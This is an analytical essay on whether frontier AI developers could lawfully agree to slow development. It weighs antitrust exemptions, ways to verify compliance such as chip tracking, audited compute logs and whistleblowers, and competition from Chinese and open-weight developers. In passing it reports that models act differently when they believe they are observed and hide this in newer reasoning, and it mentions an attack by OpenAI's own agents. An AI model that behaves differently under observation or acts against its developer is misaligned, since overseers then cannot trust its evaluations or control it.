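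The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and members can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could probably use the act for shared safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that are temporary, open to review, and demonstrably linked to reducing risk.

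Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would give companies stronger antitrust protection without a new law. It lets them make voluntary agreements under government supervision when the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the rules then have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

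Presidents have used the Defense Production Act mainly to increase supplies, so using it to slow a technology would be unusual and open to challenge. This use would also require a President who wants the agreement. Participation is voluntary, so members could leave, much as some steelmakers rejected Europe's first quotas in 1980.

A state could exempt an AI slowdown from federal antitrust law under the doctrine of *Parker v. Brown*, the California raisin case of 1943. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states themselves. Under later rulings, private companies are protected only if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. In 2015, the Court denied this protection to a North Carolina licensing board controlled by dentists because no state official was supervising it. California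 therefore could not exempt AI developers simply by inviting them to set their own limits.

A state-level slowdown would also be easy to escape. Oil producers couldn't move their wells out of Texas, but an AI developer can rent a data centre in another state. The oil quotas held only after Congress banned interstate shipments of oil produced above them. A Congress that opposed an AI slowdown could instead override the state's law.

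Congress could solve these problems by exempting an agreement from antitrust law or by passing a law that limits AI development. Felstead prefers a binding limit in principle, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but it is also the option least likely to happen soon. With an exemption, the companies might write the rules themselves, as industries largely did with the American codes of 1933. An exemption for a purely voluntary agreement would be safer from the constitutional objection that ended those codes, because it would not force anyone to comply.

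A President can't order a slowdown without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Under a suitable law, a direct order would give developers strong legal protection and could also bind American companies that refused to join. Governments could go further and agree on limits with one another, as OPEC's members do. Those members have so far not lost in an American court.

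### The case for a narrow exemption

Felstead's main argument is that legal uncertainty may deter a cautious company from cooperation that is legal. Even if a court would eventually approve an agreement, a developer might first spend years in litigation, facing triple damages, class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position. Felstead suspects that this risk is why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint safety evaluation to models they had already released. There is also precedent for a narrow exemption, since a 2015 law lets competitors share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

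*Buist* supports this argument, since the subscribers sued within a week over public statements. Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance or business review letters, but neither would have stopped the subscribers from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety. That is probably true for sharing research, but less plausible for a binding limit on development.

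Opponents distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and look for a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon propose other social goals as justifications. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel, but these objections don't depend on who raised them.

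Felstead accepts much of this. Neither article proposes a general exemption, and both say that AI needs antitrust enforcement because a few companies dominate parts of the industry. The proposed remedy is limited to specific dangers, with conditions to keep it from hiding ordinary collusion. Opponents can reply that Congress might not include those limits. One of the Chamber's experts expects politics to shape any such law and new technology to make it obsolete, and notes that agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

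The accusation that the companies are seeking protection from competition is weaker if they get only the exemption. An agreement that slowed only its members would give everyone else time to catch up, as Brazil's tin miners did. It would protect the companies from competition if they also obtained rules that newcomers could not afford to meet, or used their meetings to discuss prices and customers.

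The case for protecting conversations about safety seems strong, because the potential harm to competition is small. An exemption for actual limits on development should require more. At a minimum, each limit should need approval from a public body that can see the companies' records and end the agreement. Those conditions would answer many of the objections, but only if the administration were willing to apply them.

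### Permission in Europe

American permission would not make a slowdown legal in Europe, where the same companies sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

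European law has a clearer exception than American law for agreements that restrict competition. Such an agreement can be legal if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the benefit of lower pollution to society as a whole, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines.

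AI developers would find it harder to quantify the disasters they had prevented. If every leading developer joined, they would also have to show that enough competition remained. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

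## Whether cheating on an AI slowdown could be detected

Even if developers could legally agree to a limit, one could secretly exceed it. The regimes that caught cheats most reliably counted goods where producers could not easily hide them. Texas checked oil before it crossed the state line, customs officers abroad checked the stamps on coffee, and Quebec sends all bulk maple syrup through one seller. AI progress cannot be inspected at a border, so most proposals would count compute instead. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

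### Chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow each one to a registered data centre. If a chip went missing, they would find out when the delivery arrived short. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that this tracking would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under supervision, though they did not assess the legal or commercial obstacles.

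Chips that companies already own are harder to count. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The million untraced chips are only 5 per cent of the total, but if they are about as powerful as H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), they add up to roughly twice the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity then, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so OpenAI's capacity was enough for about 460,000 of them. The untraced chips probably belong to many different owners, however.

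Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is running. A coffee exporter needed new stamps for every shipment, but an AI chip can run for years after a single sale. The nearest equivalent to a stamp would be a licence that a chip needs to renew regularly to keep working. Researchers have proposed chips that work this way, as well as devices that would record what a chip runs. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote on 1 December that the tools for checking workloads were not ready to deploy. David is a blogger who disclaims expertise, but specialists have reached the same conclusion.

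### Power and construction

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and big cooling equipment, and it usually takes long enough to build that satellites can photograph it before it starts operating. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes.

| Size of site, in H100s or equivalent | Power, megawatts | Could outsiders find it? |
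|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | About 10 | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 | It is hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 | Almost nothing distinguishes it from outside |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold will also become less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much computing after three years.

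Inspectors could probably cover all the large data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. There must be more by now, but visiting 1,325 sites once a year would mean only about 25 visits a week. For comparison, the federal board in East Texas handled more than 6,000 applications a year with a small staff.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors use satellites and also records from the companies that supply data centres, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

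Hidden sites matter most for an agreement between countries. An American developer with auditors in its offices would have to hide its chip purchases as well as the building.

### From a company's log to a public report

Larsen and Dean call the audited reports in their plan verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would first log every job that runs on its chips. If a researcher used 1,000 H100s for three days, the company would record 72,000 chip-hours, the researcher's name, the dates, the code and the data. It would convert hours on other kinds of chip into H100-hours to add them up. With 300,000 H100s in total, the company would have about 100 million chip-hours in a two-week period, and this job would account for 0.07 per cent of them.

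Next, the company would use AI and human reviewers to decide whether each job counts as capabilities R&D. It would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor then has to confirm that the company used the logged compute as it claims and make sure that the log includes all of the company's compute.

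Inspectors could use bills to help find unreported compute, much as Europe's steel inspectors compared reported output with purchases of electricity and oxygen. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. If Anthropic left 5 per cent of that out of the log, it would have to explain about $500 million of spending in three months. OpenAI rents most of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which keep their own records. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably tell when a customer was splitting up its work to avoid regulation.

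The auditor would need access to private contracts to do this. Anthropic published largely audited accounts in October, before its planned stock market listing. The accounts did not show how much the company paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, as Strauss and O'Reilly complained in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026).

Finally, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities R&D, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of the compute classed this way had gone to capabilities R&D, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time. If the figure were 2 per cent, one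 report would include a mislabelled project 45 per cent of the time, and four reports over eight weeks would include at least one 91 per cent of the time. The sample would expose a mislabelled project only if someone recognised it as capabilities R&D.

Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version of the system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 19 per cent for capabilities R&D might be using 25 per cent, nearly a third more than it reported. Nobody has tested the system on a company that wanted to cheat.

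Anthropic has published a small part of what such a report would contain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's estimate for one week. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Until they do, readers have to trust Anthropic's estimate and its choice of week.

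Lifland argues that nearly every other limit would also require these disclosures. For example, if only models at least nine months old were allowed to do AI research, an auditor would have to know that no unmonitored chips were running a newer model.

### What compute figures miss

Because safety research often makes models more capable, Larsen and Dean would count any project with a positive effect on capability as capabilities R&D, even if its purpose was safety. Under this strict rule, someone would still have to predict a project's effect before it is finished. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could instead estimate how much a company would gain by using the results in its best models, and adjust the limits accordingly, though that gain would also be difficult to judge.

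Serving customers can also contribute to research, because a company can train on their conversations. In Larsen and Dean's example, 19 per cent of compute serves customers, and about a tenth of that produces training data. The log would mark such data. But auditors could not read conversations that a company had promised customers not to store, so they would need other evidence for part of this category.

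Better algorithms are the hardest to count. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less compute than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer still needs a lot of compute to learn which ideas are useful. Auditors would be much more likely to notice the large experiments.

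How much a compute limit slows progress depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this model, cutting research compute by 70 per cent, roughly as Larsen and Dean propose, slows software progress by 42 per cent if labour stays the same. A company could cancel the effect with 2.7 times as much research labour. It could not hire that many experts quickly, but AI may soon do most of the research. AIs doing research also run on chips, so an accurate log would count their compute as capabilities R&D. The model's exponents are assumptions, and a compute limit would work better if experiments are harder to replace with labour than those exponents imply.

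Limiting only large training runs would not restrict this research. Lifland warns that unused improvements would then accumulate and cause a burst of progress when training resumed.

### Testing unreleased models

Evaluators could measure capability directly instead of counting its inputs. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing.

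METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to slow down by a fifth and kept its promise, the figure would have fallen to about 1.5, which is still within the interval. Test scores could therefore reveal a large breach over many months, but probably not a small one over a few weeks.

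Krywko describes further difficulties with auditing in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but that auditors who work alongside staff befriend them and find it harder to criticise them. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think they are talking to. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not.

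Auditors may also depend on the company they are checking. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 of AI credits that METR used to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents. California lawmakers have passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification might help with standards, but it would come late for a slowdown that starts in 2027.

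### Employees who report violations

An employee can reveal a breach that no meter would record, such as an instruction to label capabilities R&D as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies might be enough to verify a compute limit, though it would prefer to have auditors as well. Some staff would probably be willing to speak up, since 1,171 employees signed the July statement on pacing.

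A breach is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it that year is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. As AI takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing may become less reliable just when a limit matters most.

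### Twenty-eight ways to check research

In his June paper, Scher examines how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would be much stricter than pacing, but many of the same checks could apply to both.

He lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring known developers and five for checking what registered chips do. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which he acknowledges is not verification in the usual sense. The table shows some of the 28.

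| Mechanism | Precedent | Scher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels and rewards | The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Easy to start and among the best ways to find secret projects |
| Statements signed by several employees | American executives certify company accounts | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| AI review of all research code | Programmers use AI to find bugs | Among the best checks on known developers, but inspectors must prove that it covers everything |
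| Monitoring what chips run | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Needs significant research first |
| Chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for films and music | Technically difficult, and the precedent has a poor record |
| Lie detection | CIA staff take polygraph tests | Unproven, though a weak signal could prompt an investigation |

Scher warns that some mechanisms for detecting cheating could help a government suppress legitimate research or spy on its opponents, while whistleblowing carries little such risk. He does not say exactly which mechanisms governments should reject. Software that monitors everything researchers do at work seems especially open to abuse, even though many companies already use something similar.

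He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Until AI can do research by itself, a secret project needs both chips and scarce experts, and governments can watch the experts. After that, it needs only chips. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall, and his ranking of the mechanisms is informal.

### Trade secrets and national security

An AI inspector may see a training method that a rival could copy at once, whereas a steel inspector who learned a mill's output could do the mill little harm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on something it had to leave out.

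The public loses information under this arrangement. In August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Members of an agreement could do without this evidence if they trusted the auditor, as Finland's plywood makers did with the certified auditor who checked their figures.

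Rival governments would have more trouble finding an auditor they both trusted. Each would worry that inspectors might steal a model or learn about military uses. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, would reveal the least, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that they would not be enough to rule out secret development. Inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs.

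Shutting data centres down would be simpler to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a chip has no power without seeing any code. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way. A shutdown would protect secrets, but companies would lose the revenue from serving customers, which Larsen and Dean's plan is designed to preserve.

### How long detection might take

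Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden data centre could be, but not how long it would take to find. The delays in Anthropic's and METR's 2026 publications give a rough idea of how quickly outsiders learn about a cooperating developer.

| Information about Anthropic | Date or period | Published | Delay, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter accounts | To 30 September | 2 November | 33 |
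| Division of research compute | 13 to 20 July | 17 September | 59 |
| METR's view that models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | 15 July | 5 November | 113 |

The last finding comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 113 days brings as much progress as about seven months did before.

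Nobody was looking for cheating in any of these cases, and a formal system could find it faster. With reports every two weeks, the auditor might notice a breach within a month. The four-firm cartel could tolerate a lag of nine quarters, but an AI developer could gain far more in that time than a firm that oversells. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even several days could be too slow once AI is improving itself, because the intelligence explosion might already be over.

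### Compared with oil and coffee

Regulators could probably count new chips, large data centres and a known developer's total compute about as reliably as Texas counted oil shipments. All three leave records with suppliers, who could also enforce a limit. A chip maker could refuse to deliver, and a cloud company could cut off a customer, much as customs officers turned away coffee without stamps.

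Measuring how a developer divides compute between research and other uses is harder than counting bags of coffee, because the division depends on what people decide to call research. With an error of 6 per cent of total compute, a developer could exceed a 19 per cent limit by nearly a third without anyone being sure it had. Analysts who estimate OPEC's output from tanker movements would notice an excess that large. Regulators could allow for the error by setting a lower limit, but they would have to cap the reported share for capabilities R&D at about 13 per cent to be confident that the true share stayed below 19 per cent.

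No such margin would cover small experiments and new ideas, which nobody can count at all.

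## Outsiders: developers who do not join

An AI slowdown could fail because of developers who never joined, even if auditors caught every breach by its members. New competitors ended far more of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies than cheating did.

### Who would stay outside

The strongest outsiders to an agreement among the leading American developers would be Chinese. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The tin agreement's main problem was a single country, Brazil. Persuading one or two Chinese companies to join would achieve much less than persuading Brazil would have, because other Chinese companies could take their place.

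Many of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) found no Western open-weight model as capable as the best Chinese ones. Brazil could sell each tonne of tin only once, but people can copy a published model without limit, and its developer can't recall it if it proves dangerous.

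Some outsiders would be American. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, includes neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-ups. Staff who disliked a slowdown could also leave and use their knowledge to found a company that builds on an open-weight model, though they would still need chips and money. A voluntary agreement could not bind such newcomers, but a law could, as the American codes of 1933 bound every firm in an industry.

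Governments could also keep developing AI in their own military or intelligence programmes. Nobody outside a secret programme can tell how far behind it is, because it releases no models for others to test.

### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long a follower takes to match a score the leaders have reached. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of the gap in cyberattack skill. The other estimates in the table are for general capability. Closed models have weights that their developers keep private.

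| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models | July 2026 | 4 to 8 months | AI Futures Project |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Just Security |

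In July the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. Moonshot's own results were more modest. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

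*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that by late October a newer Moonshot model was three points behind the best American one on Artificial Analysis's index. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. It is hard to see a clear trend in these figures, and four to eight months still seems a reasonable estimate of the gap.

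### Learning from the leaders

AI developers learn a great deal from one another, unlike Brazil's tin miners, who didn't need to learn anything from Malaysia to produce more. A slowdown by the leading developers would therefore also slow the followers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. They can copy methods, often by working out from public information how a rival built its model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months and may have needed only a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

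Followers can also use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this reduces the compute they need several-fold. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the tests they were optimised for, and companies that use distillation still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

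Copying and distillation help a company catch up with the leaders, but it needs its own discoveries to overtake them. If the leaders halted, their followers would therefore slow down but not stop. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

That estimate implies a considerable slowdown in China. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on its capabilities index and that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year. Followers who kept up that pace would close the gap in about seven months, so taking a year means advancing by only 8 points a year.

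Followers would take longer to catch up if the leaders slowed down than if they stopped. If the leaders advance by 7 points a year and followers still advance by 14, the followers will catch up in 14 months. If having less to copy slows the followers to 10 points a year, they will need two years and eight months. Nobody has measured how much followers would slow, so the range matters more than any single figure.

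The design of a limit can also give outsiders an advantage. Under the AI Futures Project's suggested age limit, an American developer would have to wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If the developer released the model immediately and a Chinese company matched it four months later, the Chinese company could use its own version for research five months before the American developer could use the original. Moving compute to customers could also help rivals by making the outputs they train on cheaper to collect.

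### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

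Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead to between four and six months, from between 12 and 18. The forum's members compete with the companies they accuse, but Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving from distillation gives the claim some independent support.

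American companies could make distillation harder by releasing new models only to trusted customers at first. One company can't achieve much this way, because a rival can distil any comparable model that another company sells openly. If they all limited releases together, a court might treat that as an illegal restriction of output. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

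A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect this kind of coordination. Companies could agree to delay developing or releasing AI to address listed security risks, including distillation by China. They would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill could help companies both deal with outsiders and coordinate part of the slowdown itself.

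### Chips, money and power

Coffee importers could limit purchases from countries outside the agreement. The United States can similarly restrict which chips Chinese AI developers buy, since the best chips depend on American and allied technology.

The restrictions appear to have had some effect. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Written evidence to the U.S. Congress (2025) cited an admission by DeepSeek's founder that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power to match American results. It also cited reports that pressure to use Chinese chips had delayed their models.

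Money is a barrier mainly for smaller companies. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups were short of compute and capital. Even Alibaba planned to invest only about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Electricity doesn't seem to be holding China back. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said China had the engineers, power and capital it needed and lacked only hardware.

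Chinese companies have got around the chip controls by obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and they can also rent chips abroad through cloud services. The controls may even have strengthened the open-weight outsiders. DW reports that Chinese companies responded by building many cheaper open models on less advanced technology. According to Axios, Kimi K3 costs 40 per cent less to use than models near the frontier.

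Epoch AI still thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres faster than Chinese companies, and they can run more AI models to speed up their research. After those two or three years, China's chip industry may have caught up.

The compute gap gives American developers some room to slow down. A company with ten times as much research compute as a Chinese rival would still have three times as much after a 70 per cent cut, which is roughly what Larsen and Dean propose. But if distillation let the rival make the same progress with a third of the compute, the two would advance at about the same speed. The plan therefore depends heavily on keeping chips scarce in China and making distillation difficult.

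Anthropic has asked the American government to do both. This would protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible, and Anthropic's sales. Texas oil producers had similarly mixed motives when they lobbied for limits on foreign oil. An agreement may need such protection even if the companies asking for it stand to profit.

### Would restraint give away the lead?

Amodei expects an agreement with authoritarian governments to be hard to verify. He argues that until there is one, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese developers would take the risks American ones were avoiding, and that even if they succeeded, China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

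By this standard, there is little room for delay. If every leading American company delayed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic has, and China did not slow at all, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of a four-to-eight-month lead. The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would use up the whole lead.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless supports slowing down without China. If China were about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again. The group also points out that these companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so China might soon obtain whatever they built. Slowing development while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered. This is plausible only if the companies improve their security in time.

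Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks a slowdown would harm the United States in two ways. China might reach superintelligence first, and requirements for testing and recall would discourage American open-weight models, leaving other countries to build on Chinese ones. Leavy's second point is stronger. A developer can't recall published weights, so strict rules would favour closed models, and Chinese open-weight models are already widely used. In the first point, Leavy assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend much on American progress, but the evidence on distillation makes this doubtful.

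Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but doubts that a small lead on AI tests would produce military dominance, which also requires factories, minerals and trained soldiers. He also worries that an overwhelming American lead might prompt China to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. If he is right, Amodei overestimates the danger of giving up part of the lead to work on safety and underestimates the danger of trying to extend it.

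### What China would gain by joining

Chinese officials have expressed some of the same fears. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The government has also said it will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, but neither statement commits China to slow AI development.

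China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites and apps, and would exempt technology already published as open source. They could help Beijing police its companies under a future agreement, but as drafted they would not slow development or stop the spread of published open-weight models.

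Before the two governments' AI dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress urged them to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. IFP, another American think tank, wants them to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that progress may be slow because, in both countries, the people who know how to test AI models often have no authority, and the officials with authority can't evaluate the models.

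An outsider in the four-firm example earned as much as it would have by joining, so it had no reason to join. China has more reason to join, because its own models could cause the catastrophe an agreement is meant to prevent. It would also gain if a limit stopped American companies from using AI research to pull further ahead. The head of Zhipu has said that the gap may already be widening.

China would probably object to a limit that slowed everyone equally, since that would preserve the American lead. Smaller coffee exporters had the same complaint about quotas based on past exports. A common ceiling on capability would let China catch up, but the United States would have to give up its lead. OPEC+ faced a similar choice in 2020 and gave Russia the same baseline as Saudi Arabia.

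Looser chip controls would be an obvious incentive to offer China for joining, but they would also give it more of the compute it would need to break the agreement.

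## Shocks, growing temptation and retaliation

Any participant's reasons for keeping to an AI slowdown would change with events. Slumps, frosts and wars tested the commodity cartels, and AI developers face comparable shocks.

### Five kinds of shock

A sudden rise in customer demand would probably make developers less tempted to break a slowdown at first. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom tempts cartel members to cheat because they can sell extra output at once. A developer that cheats on a slowdown instead does extra research, which earns nothing until the better model is ready. As the economist Li Gan writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), customers, capability research and safety research compete for the same chips. Secretly moving chips to research during a surge would therefore cost a company more revenue than usual. OpenAI was already turning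 away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers in September 2026. If companies expect the surge to last, however, a better model also becomes more valuable, which increases the gain from cheating.

A funding squeeze slows AI development directly but probably makes an agreement less stable. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders became noticeably more anxious about AI in October. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, Parekh reports. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (JRJ, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default rose to a level more typical of junk-rated borrowers, although technology giants still raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

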